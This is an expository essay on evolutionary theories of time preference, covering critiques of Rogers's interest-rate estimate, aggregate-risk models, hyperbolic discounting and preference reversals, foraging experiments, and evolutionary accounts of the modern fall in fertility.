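Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept Rogers's general approach but reject the 2% figure. They mainly object that nothing guarantees mothers make the transfer he describes. His formula gives the rate at which a mother is indifferent to giving her daughter slightly more. It predicts the market interest rate only if mothers reach that point of indifference.

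Mothers of different ages cannot all be indifferent to saving at the same interest rate. Suppose mothers of 20 and 30 each save for a newborn daughter to use when she reaches her mother's current age. Without population growth, each mother is indifferent if her savings double by then, which requires an interest rate of 3.5% for the younger mother and 2.3% for the older one. At a market rate of 3%, savings grow by a factor of 1.8 in 20 years and 2.5 in 30 years, so the younger mother should save nothing for this purpose, while the older one should keep saving more.

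Robson and Szentes also construct a population in which parents do save for their children, but the children use the savings at a younger age than their parents were when they saved. Those savings determine the interest rate, and at that rate nobody makes a same-age transfer. The rate depends on how strongly food affects survival at two different ages, so it can't be calculated from kinship and generation length alone.

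Another problem is that Rogers uses Fisher's reproductive value, which treats all newborns as equally valuable. Children whose parents can give them more food are more likely to survive and so have a higher reproductive value. In Robson and Szentes's example, parents who used Fisher's measure would save too little. Rogers also ignores the chance that the intended recipient will die before the benefit arrives.

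The principle that a parent should discount a child's benefit for relatedness as well as for time still stands. But the match between 2.4% and observed interest rates is not good evidence for the theory, because the theory does not generally predict 2.4%.

### Patience without savings

Selection could have shaped patience even among foragers, who couldn't save most of their food because it soon rotted. There are other ways to give up something now for something later. As Rogers points out, every animal that builds a nest or a burrow does so.

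Robson and Robalino answer that foragers transferred food between people of different ages. Data from the Ache, Hiwi and Hadza, who still lived as hunter-gatherers in the twentieth century, show that children eat far more than they produce and adults produce far more than they eat. This works like a loan that people receive in childhood and repay as adults. Chimpanzees feed themselves almost entirely, apart from their mothers' milk. Humans can have such a long childhood only because they live long enough to produce the surplus that feeds children. If foragers produced and ate the same amounts at each age but died as early as chimpanzees, the adults could not cover the children's deficit.

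In the example with a constant population, there are four one-year-olds and two two-year-olds for every three-year-old. If each one-year-old gives up one unit of food, each three-year-old can have four more. The Euler–Lotka equation gives a unit of fertility at age one four times the weight of a unit at age three, so the group can exchange food between ages at the same rate as the equation weights fertility. If food has the same effect on fertility at every age, it is best to pool all the food and share it equally. Each person then eats as they would if they could borrow and save over their whole life.

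*The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* supports part of this argument. In its single-sex model, moving food between ages earns a return equal to the population growth rate if none is wasted. Transfers raise fitness when people's rate of time preference is higher than that return. The model also suggests that the rate of time preference is U-shaped over life, so the young and the old should be the least patient.

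Robson and Robalino acknowledge that it isn't obvious why selfish individuals would share food so widely. Another gap in their argument is that selection can act on patience only through individuals' choices, and an individual's patience has little influence on how food is shared if the whole band decides. They mention privately owned tools such as bows and arrows, which would have let people shift small amounts of consumption from one age to another. Such choices may have been enough for selection to act on patience, but we don't know how much they affected fitness.

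### Risks that everyone shares

Robson and Samuelson's solution to the low predicted rate depends on the difference between idiosyncratic risk, which falls on each individual separately, and aggregate risk, which affects a whole population at once.

Suppose that each year is equally likely to be good or bad for an individual. In a good year it leaves two descendants, and in a bad year it has an even chance of leaving one or none. The average number of descendants is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25. If the risk is idiosyncratic and the population is large, half of its members do well every year and the population grows by 25% a year. After 20 years it is about 87 times as large.

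If the risk is aggregate, the whole population doubles in a good year and halves in a bad one. Ten good years and ten bad ones leave it at its original size. Its expected size after 20 years is still 87 times the original, but this average depends heavily on very unlikely histories, such as 20 good years in a row, which would multiply the population by about a million.

Over the long run, good and bad years occur in proportion to their probabilities, and their effects multiply. The growth rate of a type exposed to aggregate risk is therefore the average of the logarithms, (ln 2 + ln ½)/2 = 0. If each individual faced the same risk independently, the type would grow faster, at a rate equal to the logarithm of the average, ln 1.25 = 0.22.

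#### How crashes leave impatience unchanged

Now suppose that some shared disaster, such as an epidemic or a harsh winter, kills the same fraction of every age group. The population shrinks but the proportions of young and old stay the same. Its long-run growth rate is

growth rate without any deaths + average of ln(share surviving).

The timing of births affects only the first term. Selection therefore favours the same trade-off between early and late births as it would in a population with no deaths, and the rate of time preference equals the growth rate that population would have. Shared disasters can keep actual growth at zero without making people more patient.

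In the version published in 2009, Robson and Samuelson conclude that shared mortality risk pushes the discount rate above the sum of actual population growth and average mortality. If disasters affect ages differently, the discount rate may also change with age. In their 2008 draft, it falls with age under conditions they find plausible, but rises in a case where the risk to newborns depends on their parents' age.

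#### The 5.5% calculation

Robson and Robalino put numbers on this argument. They use data on the Ache to estimate that an adult woman has a 15% chance of giving birth to a daughter in a given year. Counting only daughters fits the model, in which each individual reproduces alone. If women have children from age 15 to 45 and nobody dies before then, the growth factor solves

1 = 0.15/G¹⁵ + 0.15/G¹⁶ + … + 0.15/G⁴⁵.

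The solution is G = 1.057, or growth of 5.5% a year. Mortality must then bring actual growth down to about zero. Suppose that 2% of people die in an ordinary year, and that each year there is a 5% chance of a disaster that kills half the population. Ordinary deaths reduce growth by 0.95 × 2% = 1.9 percentage points, and disasters reduce it by 0.05 × ln 2, or 3.5 points. Together they bring growth close to zero, but the discount rate is still 5.5%.

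A rarer and deadlier disaster would have the same effect on growth. The table compares the two.

| | 5% yearly chance of losing half | 1% yearly chance of losing 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without deaths | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Long-run growth with deaths | about 0% | about 0% |
| An individual's average yearly risk of death | 4.4% | about 3% |
| Rate of time preference | 5.5% | 5.5% |

In the first case, most of the 5.5% comes from a high average risk of death. Someone who discounted only for their own average risk would have a rate of about 4.4%, so the fact that the risk is shared adds only about one percentage point. In the second case, it adds about 2.5 points. This effect, which distinguishes the theory from ordinary discounting for death, is therefore large only if disasters are extremely severe.

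The calculation also omits infants' higher mortality. If a fifth of newborns died in infancy, in addition to the deaths already counted, the discount rate would fall from 5.5% to 4.7%.

#### Were there enough crashes?

Modern hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2% a year, according to Gurven and Kaplan, although average growth over human evolution was near zero. One explanation is that populations grew for long periods between occasional sudden collapses. *Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins 2013) concludes that, in that case, growth in the good times determines the rate of time preference. Adding 2% growth to ordinary mortality of 2% gives a rate of about 4%, without any assumption about how severe the collapses were.

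Robson and Robalino also cite a genetic study by Hu and colleagues (2023), which suggests that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. This is weak support for the calculation, because a single hundredfold drop, spread over a million years, reduces average growth by less than 0.001 percentage points a year. The severe version of the calculation needs a loss of 97% about once a century.

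The disasters must also affect everyone who carries the trait. If an epidemic wipes out one band while others nearby prosper and spread into the empty land, the risk is closer to idiosyncratic for the population as a whole. Unlike a failed hunt or a local flood, climate could have affected large regions at once.

### Does the difference depend on counting in years?

Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, challenge the distinction between shared and individual risk. The example of doubling and halving counts the population once a year. If births and deaths instead happen continuously, a changing environment alters the growth rate from moment to moment, and growth rates add up over time. A population that grows at 10% a year half the time and shrinks at 10% a year the other half ends up with zero growth. A population in which half the individuals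 face the good rate and half the bad rate at any moment also has zero growth, so it makes no difference here whether the risk is shared.

However, Robatto and Szentes treat natural disasters separately, as sudden drops in population. Robatto told the Wisconsin School of Business that people's behaviour does depend on whether the risk is aggregate or idiosyncratic in the case of disasters, but not in the case of environmental changes such as variations in food and water. This objection largely doesn't affect the 5.5% calculation, which relies on sudden deaths. It is a stronger objection to the idea that ordinary good and bad seasons have the same effect.

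Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, reply that the result of Robatto and Szentes requires birth and death rates to be the same at every age. Under that assumption, a newborn can reproduce immediately. Real children take years to mature, and this delay has much the same effect as the yearly steps in the original model. If everyone reproduced at exactly one age, the continuous model would give essentially the same results as the yearly one. With a realistic age structure, idiosyncratic risk is usually better for growth, but under some conditions shared risk to the fertility of the young makes a population grow faster.

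### An experiment with a shared laser

People may have evolved to dislike shared risk if it slowed the growth of ancestral populations. Robson and Robalino explain why with a 2001 model by Philip Curry, in which selection favours individuals who have many offspring relative to everyone else. An offspring makes up a larger share of the next generation when others have few, so individuals do better by succeeding when others fail than by succeeding and failing together with them.

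Oprea and Robalino tested this in 2024. Subjects chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. If it missed the stack, they earned money for each box, and if it hit, they earned nothing. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes. Subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

In one version, the subject's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and the same laser applied to everyone. Subjects took less risk than when they were alone, although their own chances were the same. They may have been reluctant to gamble with other people's money, so in a second version each subject chose only for themselves, after seeing the stacks of 30 others who faced the same laser. Subjects again took less risk than when they were alone.

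Seeing the other stacks might have led subjects to copy them. In a third version, subjects saw the same information, but their own stack hung from the ceiling, so they tended to win when the others lost. They took slightly more risk than when alone, although the difference was not statistically significant, so imitation is unlikely to explain the caution in the second version.

The effect was small but statistically significant. Oprea and Robalino describe risk aversion by the exponent on money in a utility function, where a lower exponent means more aversion. Making the choice for everyone reduced the average exponent of 0.738 by 0.0118, which amounts to about a fifth of a box for a person with the average exponent. The difference between men and women was similar in size.

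The theory also concerns risks shared by a large population, whereas the subjects shared theirs with only 30 people. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may apply a rule of thumb that evolved for larger groups. The experiment supports the claim that people are averse to shared risk, but it did not measure patience, so it provides little evidence about whether population crashes made people impatient.

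### Comparing the prediction with measured rates

Robson and Robalino argue that a rate of about 5% fits most estimates from outside the laboratory, including the moderate values William Nordhaus used in his 1994 analysis of global warming. That rate is far below the 12 to 20% that Robson and Samuelson mentioned in 2008. Someone with a rate of 5.5% values a benefit ten years away at 58% of the same benefit today, compared with 14% at a rate of 20%.

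Laboratory experiments may also produce rates well above 5%. Robson and Robalino doubt that these rates apply outside the laboratory. They suggest that subjects may have trouble evaluating delayed payments, just as subjects in Oprea's earlier experiments undervalued payments that were certain but hard to work out. This is plausible, but the experiments they cite concern risk, not delay. Without a similar test for delayed payments, the high rates remain a problem for the theory.

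Even an accurate estimate of people's impatience would not settle how much weight governments should give the distant future. At a discount rate of 5.5%, a benefit a century away counts for only 0.4% as much as the same benefit today. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate policy used a rate near zero on philosophical grounds, and evidence about how preferences evolved does not bear directly on that argument.

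#### Patience across countries

The model also predicts higher discount rates in populations that survive high mortality. A rise in mortality that affects all ages equally does not change the discount rate by itself, because it reduces population growth by the same amount. But a population can survive high mortality only if its fertility is also high, and higher fertility raises the discount rate.

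In the model with three ages and equal fertility at each age, a population of constant size needs 1.14 offspring per adult per period if half its members die each period, and 0.51 if a fifth die. Delaying an offspring by one period reduces its weight by 50% in the first population and by 20% in the second. People whose ancestors had high mortality and high fertility should therefore be less patient.

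Falk and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found large differences in patience. Swedes were among the most patient and Egyptians among the less patient. Robson and Robalino ask whether Sweden historically had lower mortality and fertility than Egypt, but they have no estimates for the last few thousand years.

Sweden's patience would also fit Hansson and Stuart's theory. In Collins's account, they argue that harsh natural environments favour people with a stronger preference for saving, and they link this to regions with hard winters. Estimates of past mortality and fertility would help distinguish the two explanations, because only Robson and Robalino's requires patient populations to have had low rates of both.

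Patience may also differ because people adjust it to the conditions they observe, and Robson and Robalino show that selection can favour such adjustment. Wilson and Daly found that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with high mortality tended to have children earlier, which is consistent with this explanation. Falk and colleagues also relate patience to geography, culture, language and religion. A correlation between ancestral mortality and modern impatience would therefore be weak evidence of genetic evolution unless it held among people who now live under similar conditions.

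## Preference for the present

A forager who weights food by the age at which they eat it never has a reason to change a plan as its date approaches, but people do change their plans. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin suggest that in February most people would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but that they tend to put the job off as April 1 approaches.

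Economists call this a preference reversal and often explain it by hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay. For example, a reward t days away might have a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t).

| Choice | Value of the 5 | Value of the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 now or 8 in ten days | 5 | 4 |
| 5 in thirty days or 8 in forty days | 1.25 | 1.6 |

Someone with these weights takes the 5 if it is available today, but prefers the 8 if both rewards are thirty days further off. If they apply the same formula again on day 30, they will take the 5. This reversal could not happen with a constant discount rate, because ten extra days of waiting would always reduce a reward's value by the same proportion.

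Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that economists use "hyperbolic discounting" for two different patterns. In the first, a person is more patient when choosing between distant rewards than between near ones. In the second, a person changes their mind about a single choice as time passes. A theory can explain the first pattern without explaining the second.

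### An unknown risk of losing the reward

A blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen may lose them to a flock of crows. If crows arrive at a constant rate of λ per day, the berries survive for t days with probability e^(−λt), and the bird should discount them at rate λ.

In 1998 Peter Sozou asked what happens if the risk is constant but the bird does not know how large it is. Suppose that its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. The berries' expected chance of surviving is then

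∫ 10e^(−10λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 10/(10 + t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t),

where the integral runs over all positive values of λ. This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The discount rate falls with delay because berries that last a long time are probably in a place that crows seldom visit. As *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes, Sozou's account leaves no role for a dislike of waiting as such.

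Under this account, however, the bird does not change its mind. After thirty days without crows, it should lower its estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1/40, or 0.025. The chance that a reward survives another ten days is now 40/50, so the 8 is worth 6.4, more than the 5, and the bird still waits for it. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that such an agent should become even more determined to wait. In this example its determination stays the same, because the 8 is worth 28% more than the 5 on both day 0 and day 30.

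The bird would switch to the 5 only if it ignored the thirty safe days. A known risk that falls over time does not explain the switch either, because the risk between days 30 and 40 is the same whenever the bird considers it. Sozou's result therefore explains why people might be more patient about distant rewards from an unfamiliar source, but not why they abandon a plan.

### Rewards that may arrive early

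In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, preferences reverse over time because the date of the reward is uncertain. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 5 and will probably ripen on day 30, while the blackberries are worth 8 and will probably ripen on day 40. As seen from day 0, each bush has a 1% chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. Crows arrive at a known rate of 0.1 a day.

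| Day, if nothing has ripened or disappeared | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| 30 | 5.00 | 3.25 |

The bird starts at the blackberries and should move to the raspberries on about day 14. At the start, about 90% of the blackberries' value comes from the chance that they ripen early. Each day without ripe fruit reduces that chance. The raspberries' value falls too, but by less, because their payoff is smaller.

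This reversal benefits the bird, so the bird would not want to prevent it. To explain harmful reversals, Dasgupta and Maskin assume that an animal can tell how large a reward is and when it is likely to arrive, but not how uncertain the arrival time is. Selection therefore gives it urges that suit the usual amount of uncertainty. In a laboratory where food always arrives on schedule, one option is best throughout, so an animal that changes its mind is making a mistake.

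They apply this to experiments on pigeons that Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie began in the 1970s. In a simplified version, a pigeon chose between a small early meal and a larger late one, and could switch before the small meal arrived. A third key, available only at the start, removed the chance to switch. Many pigeons that had chosen the larger meal later switched to the small one, but few switched the other way. Pigeons rarely used the third key at first. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched to the small meal.

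The theory fits this pattern, but so does any account in which pigeons are impulsive and can learn from experience. What distinguishes the theory is its claim about how often rewards arrived early in the ancestral environment, which nobody has measured. Its predictions also depend on when each reward could arrive early. If only the raspberries could ripen early during the first ten days, then ten days without ripe fruit would make the raspberries less attractive but leave the blackberries as attractive as before. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that some species may therefore show no reversals. They also find it puzzling that animals that learn to block an urge have not evolved a way to switch it off.

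### Separate scales and blurred dates

Netzer derives a conflict between short-run and long-run interests from the rule that utility should be steep where choices are frequent and mistakes are harmful. A made-up example shows how such a conflict could arise. Suppose one scale guides choices about food at hand, which mostly involve small amounts, and values 5 units at 0.6 and 8 units at 0.7. Another scale, flatter for small amounts, guides plans and values 5 units at 0.5 and 8 units at 0.8. If waiting ten days reduces utility by a quarter on either scale, 5 units today are worth more than 8 units in ten days (0.6 against 0.525). But in a plan where the 8 units also come ten days after the 5, the 8 units are worth more (0.6 against 0.5).

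The weakness is that the direction of the conflict depends on which choices our ancestors faced and how often. If they had faced a different mix of choices, the scale for plans could have been the more impatient one.

*Evolution of similarity judgements in intertemporal choice* (Adriani and Sonderegger, 2014) explains why organisms might treat distant dates as the same, without relying on any differences in frequency. In the model, being able to tell two dates apart reduces fitness by a fixed amount, however distant the dates are. The benefit comes only when the reward does, so it is smaller for more distant dates. Selection therefore favours organisms that don't distinguish between distant dates. When two dates seem the same to an organism, it chooses the larger reward.

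Suppose a reward's true contribution to fitness falls by about 5% for each day of delay. Eight units in ten days are then worth 4.85 units now, so an organism that can tell today from ten days ahead correctly takes 5 units now instead. If it cannot tell day 30 from day 40, it plans to take 8 units on day 40 over 5 on day 30, and corrects this mistake when day 30 comes.

In this model, people are too patient when they plan, and their later impatience is correct. If the 8 had been better for fitness, they would have chosen it in both cases, without a reversal. Someone who commits to a plan in advance may therefore be locking in an error, whereas the usual view is that the plan is sensible and the lapse is the mistake.

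The same reasoning predicts that people are more patient about large rewards, as many studies have found. An organism gains little fitness from being able to distinguish 5 from 8, but more from being able to distinguish 500 from 800. If it sees two small amounts as equal, it takes the earlier one, even when it would do better to wait for the larger.

The model is less convincing about how people experience choosing. People know that day 40 comes after day 30, so the blurring would have to affect how much the difference matters to them. The model also suggests that selection would not have favored an ability to commit, yet people lock money in Christmas accounts, and some pigeons learn to use the third key.

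### Rules for repeated choices

A foraging animal that waits for one meal loses time it could spend finding the next. If it faces the same choice again ten minutes after each meal, a meal of size A after a delay of d minutes brings in A/(10 + d) per minute. This is the formula from the start of the section divided by ten, with minutes in place of days. Taking a meal of size 5 immediately brings in 0.5 per minute, and waiting ten minutes for a meal of size 8 brings in 0.4, so the impatient choice is correct. If both meals are delayed by another thirty minutes, the larger one is better, bringing in 0.16 per minute compared with 0.125.

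An animal that used this rule for a choice it would never face again would give up food without gaining anything in return. But the rule explains a change of mind only if the animal forgets the time it has already spent. After thirty minutes, waiting ten more adds 3 units, or 0.3 a minute, well above the animal's long-run rate of 0.16, so a forager that kept track of the whole cycle would keep waiting.

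In standard laboratory choices, the pause after a meal has little effect on what animals choose. This suggests that they weigh food against the delay just before it, rather than against the length of the whole cycle. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) discuss both this kind of short-term rate and the long-term rate, which counts all the time that foraging takes.

In 2001 David Stephens and Dick Anderson proposed that the short-term rule evolved because it works well in nature, where animals usually decide whether to stay at a patch of food or leave it. They tested blue jays in two tasks. In one, the birds chose between two pellets soon and four later. In the other, they received two pellets at a "patch" and then either stayed for two more or left to start again. The table uses one set of timings from the experiment, with two pellets after 5 seconds, four after 60 seconds, and 60 seconds between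 trials.

| Pellets per minute | Small reward, or leaving | Large reward, or staying |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term rate, both tasks | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Short-term rate, direct choice | 24 | 4 |
| Short-term rate, patch | 1.8 | 2.2 |

In the direct choice, the short-term rule leaves out the pause between trials and favors the small reward. In the patch task, a bird that leaves must wait through the pause before it eats again, so the same rule includes the pause and leads to the right choice. The jays were more patient in the patch task, as the rule predicts.

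Later experiments weakened this explanation. Stephens and McLinn (2003), in *Choice and context*, tested jays again and did not find that a single short-term rule accounted for both tasks. Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, ran similar tasks with six pigeons. The birds preferred to stay at the patch whether staying brought the larger or the smaller reward. They did so even when both rewards took 60 seconds, so delay cannot explain the preference. Staying kept on a light associated with food, while leaving turned on a light that signalled 40 seconds without food. The pigeons may have been avoiding that second light.

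Gomes-Ng and colleagues also show that "impulsive" choices are not always mistakes. When the small reward took 5 seconds, choosing it gave pigeons more food per minute than waiting for the large one. When it took 55 seconds, choosing it gave them little more than half as much food per minute as waiting, yet they still tended to choose it in the direct choice task. Results for people are also mixed. One study found that they were more patient in the patch task, and another found the same results in both tasks.

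### Difficulty in valuing delays

Perhaps people do not know how to value a delayed payment and fall back on a rough guess. If their guesses respond too little to the length of the delay, they will seem very impatient over short delays and surprisingly patient over long ones, even if their underlying discount rate is constant.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. Their 500 subjects put a value on delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months. They also put a value on "atemporal mirrors", such as $50 reduced by 4% 12 times, which the experimenters would pay immediately. The correct value of this mirror is $30.64, however patient a person is.

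The subjects made the same kind of error in both tasks. For payments with real delays, the implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year. For mirrors it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. People's answers in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34, which accounts for only about an eighth of the variation but is similar to the correlation when the same people repeat the same choices between dated payments several months later.

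In a separate experiment with 645 subjects, Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their answers and repeated some questions. The discount rate fell only a tenth as steeply in confident, consistent answers as in the rest. They infer that errors cause at least 90% of the decline. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with mirrors, because confident people may also have different preferences. But errors clearly contribute, since the discount rate fell more steeply when the experimenters wrote amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and gave subjects 25 seconds to answer.

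These errors can look like present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. A common model discounts future rewards at a constant rate and also multiplies them all by a weight β, so a β below 1 indicates present bias. Enke and colleagues fitted this model to the mirrors and got a β of 0.85, although every payment was immediate.

They also tested this more directly by keeping the gap between two payments fixed and moving both several months into the future. This lowered the implied yearly discount rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The effect was no stronger among people who were unsure of their answers, and the equivalent change in the mirrors had the opposite effect. So a small preference for the present remains after allowing for calculation errors, and this is the part that matters for preference reversals.

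The payments with real delays were mostly hypothetical, but results were similar for 500 other subjects who chose between real food-delivery vouchers. We can't infer much from either experiment about food within reach, where temptation may be stronger. Difficulty with compound percentages also can't explain why pigeons choose badly over delays of a few seconds.

### Telling a preference from a miscalculation

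Someone who has miscalculated should choose differently after seeing the correct answer or getting enough practice, but a preference should persist through both. Some pigeons learned to use the third key to remove the option of switching, which suggests an urge that experience did not correct. If they had only misjudged the two meals, experience would have taught them to wait, and they would not have needed the key. People who pay to avoid a temptation they understand well provide similar evidence.

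Experimenters could offer people small amounts of food or rest, with short delays and repeated feedback, and ask whether they would pay to commit to a choice in advance. If reversals disappeared with practice, or were just as strong in mirrors of the same choices, which keep the calculation but remove the delay, a limit on calculation would be the better explanation. If reversals persisted when subjects could correctly state the consequences of both options, a preference would be more likely.

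Even a lasting preference may not have evolved for the reasons proposed in these models. Dasgupta and Maskin's theory predicts stronger reversals in species whose food often ripens early, and weak or no reversals in species whose food arrives on a fixed schedule. The foraging account predicts that animals do best in choices that resemble their natural way of feeding. Comparing related species with different diets could test both predictions. The blurring of distant dates is harder to classify, because Adriani and Sonderegger derive it from a perceptual limit that selection itself favored. Their account would gain support if people who are better at telling distant dates apart also made less patient plans.

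## Falling birth rates

As countries develop, fewer children die and, usually some decades later, women have fewer births. Demographers call this the demographic transition and measure the fall in births by the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?* puts the world rate at almost 5 in 1950 and 2.2 today. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs a rate of about 2.1, rather than 2, to replace itself because some children die before adulthood and slightly more boys than girls are born. More than 55% of countries, with over two-thirds of the world's people, are below that level, according to a summary by Università Cattolica (2025).

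Many countries have fertility rates far below the replacement level. The European Union's rate fell to 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times's *EU fertility falls to historic low* (2026). Japan's rate reached 1.14 in 2025 after ten straight years of decline, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*, and Our World in Data gives 0.8 for South Korea. India is much poorer than any of these, yet Eastern Mirror's *India's population reaches 1.46 billion, sees decline in fertility rate* (2025) puts its rate at 1.9. Somalia and Chad have the highest rates, at 5.9.

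The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility probably dropped below replacement by 2026. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they add that most of the fall has been in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling.

### Fewer children in a time of plenty

Fewer births don't necessarily mean lower fitness, because fitness depends on how many offspring survive. A couple needs four births to raise two adults if half of all children die young, but only two if nearly all survive. Fertility, however, has fallen well below two births per couple. At the EU's current rate, and without migration, each generation would be about 64% as large as the one before, so the fifth generation from now would be about a tenth the size of today's.

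A population can shrink even when its members are maximising their fitness. In a famine, for example, even those who leave the most descendants may have few children. Having few children lowers fitness only if people could have left more descendants by having more. Most couples in rich countries have ample resources to raise more children than they do. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, writes that there is perhaps no bigger challenge than this for any model of human fertility.

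Within countries, wealthy and high-status people typically had more children than others before the demographic transition and fewer afterwards, according to *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*. Liu and Lummaa (2013) credit Daniel Vining with drawing evolutionary biologists' attention to this in 1986. A taste for food or status can't be defended as a means to offspring when people who have plenty of both have fewer children.

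### Four explanations

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, compares a dozen evolutionary hypotheses. Most of them combine or vary the four below.

| Explanation | What changed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Sex no longer leads to births by default | Births fall to the number people want as access improves |
| Investment in each child | Education pays more | Fertility falls where schooling raises earnings, and children from small families do better |
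| Competition for status | Parents spend more to keep their children ahead of others | Fertility is lowest where competition is hardest, and would rise if every family spent less |
| Imitation | People see and copy small families | Fertility falls along lines of contact, even where the cost of children has not changed |

#### Contraception

Without contraception, sex eventually led to children whether or not the couple intended it. Selection for sexual desire was therefore enough to produce births, and a separate wish for a third or fourth child would have added few more. Contraception leaves sexual desire unchanged but removes most of its effect on births. The number of children then depends on how much people want children for their own sake, a desire that selection would have strengthened less.

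This is the simplest explanation, and it fits the models of intermediate goods well. However, Colleran notes that there is almost no theoretical work on fertility decline from this perspective. The timing is also a problem, because fertility in many rich countries began to fall in the 19th century, long before the contraceptive pill. Couples who made the effort to use less reliable methods must already have wanted fewer children, and contraception doesn't explain why they did.

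#### Investment in each child

Parents must divide their time and money between their children. In the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's account, one of those Colleran reviews, labour markets reward skills that take years of schooling, and there is almost no limit to how much parents can usefully spend on helping a child acquire them.

A made-up example shows how this can reduce fertility as people get richer. Suppose parents want as many successful children as possible and have 8 units of resources to split equally among their children. A child who receives x units succeeds with probability 1 − 1/x. In this environment, the children who succeed are the ones who survive and have families. With n children, the expected number of successes is n(1 − n/8), which is highest when n is 4. Each child then gets 2 units, and on average two of the four succeed.

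Their descendants have 24 units, and survival requires no more than it used to. But people now count a child as successful only if it gets a good job, which has probability 1 − 8/x. Parents with the same wish as their ancestors now maximise n(1 − n/3), so they have 1.5 children on average and spend 16 units on each. They are three times as rich as their ancestors but have fewer than half as many children. They would leave the most survivors by having 12 children, of whom 6 would survive.

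#### Competition for status

The 8 in that formula might be what it takes for a child to learn a useful skill or to keep up with other people's children. If it is the cost of keeping up, the extra spending cancels out, as it did for the fathers who saved to win brides for their sons. If all parents spent less and the figure fell to 4, the same parents would have three children.

*Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility* (2016) models how inequality affects parents' investment in their children's skills and social rank. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) estimate how much status concerns reduce fertility. In their model, fitted to South Korea, parents care how their children's education compares with that of other children. Without this concern, the model predicts that fertility would be 28% higher. That is a large effect,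 but it would raise a rate of 0.8 only to about 1.0, so most of the gap below replacement must have other causes.

#### Imitation

People learn much of what they do by copying others, especially those with prestige. High-status positions often require long training and leave little time for children, so the people who hold them tend to have small families. Others who copy them may also have small families, even if this does not help their own careers. Colleran also describes the hypothesis that people hear less encouragement to have children as their social networks come to include fewer relatives, because relatives have a genetic interest in encouraging births and friends do not.

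Imitation can explain why fertility falls among people whose own costs have hardly changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report such a fall among poorer and less educated parents, which schooling alone doesn't easily explain because these parents spend the least on education. They think none of the usual mechanisms can explain it, and suggest that modernity itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. That describes the outcome more than it explains it. They also argue that a small change can lower fertility from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman, because children come in whole numbers, but that drop still requires one fewer child for every two women.

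These explanations are compatible. Colleran proposes separating the origin, spread and persistence of low fertility, since each may have different causes. For example, the economic return on schooling might have started the decline among the well-off, and imitation might have spread it.

### Could few children still be the best choice?

Some theorists have argued that small families maximise fitness when descendants are counted over enough generations. The wealthier children of small families might have more children themselves, or their lines might survive hard times that end poorer ones.

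Small families need a large advantage to leave as many descendants as large ones. A couple with two children instead of four will have as many grandchildren only if each child has twice as many children. If the advantage comes from surviving disasters, the disasters must be severe. Suppose a large-family type grows 30% faster per generation than a small-family type. After ten generations, its numbers have risen 14-fold relative to the other type's. To cancel that growth, a disaster once every ten generations would have to kill 93% of the large-family type and leave the small-family type unharmed. Colleran reports that modellers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which low-fertility lines outcompete high-fertility ones.

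#### Four generations in Uppsala

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Hospital and census records gave their parents' social position and the number of children in the family. A national register linked the cohort to all their descendants born by the end of 2009. The parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort members had 1.7.

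Small families did help socially. Cohort members from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than those from families with seven or more, and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher. The educational advantage was larger when the parents had a high social position. It lasted to the cohort members' grandchildren but became much weaker. Parents' family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the cohort members, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

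Small family size brought no matching reproductive benefit. Beyond the cohort members, descendants of small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they did not have more children.

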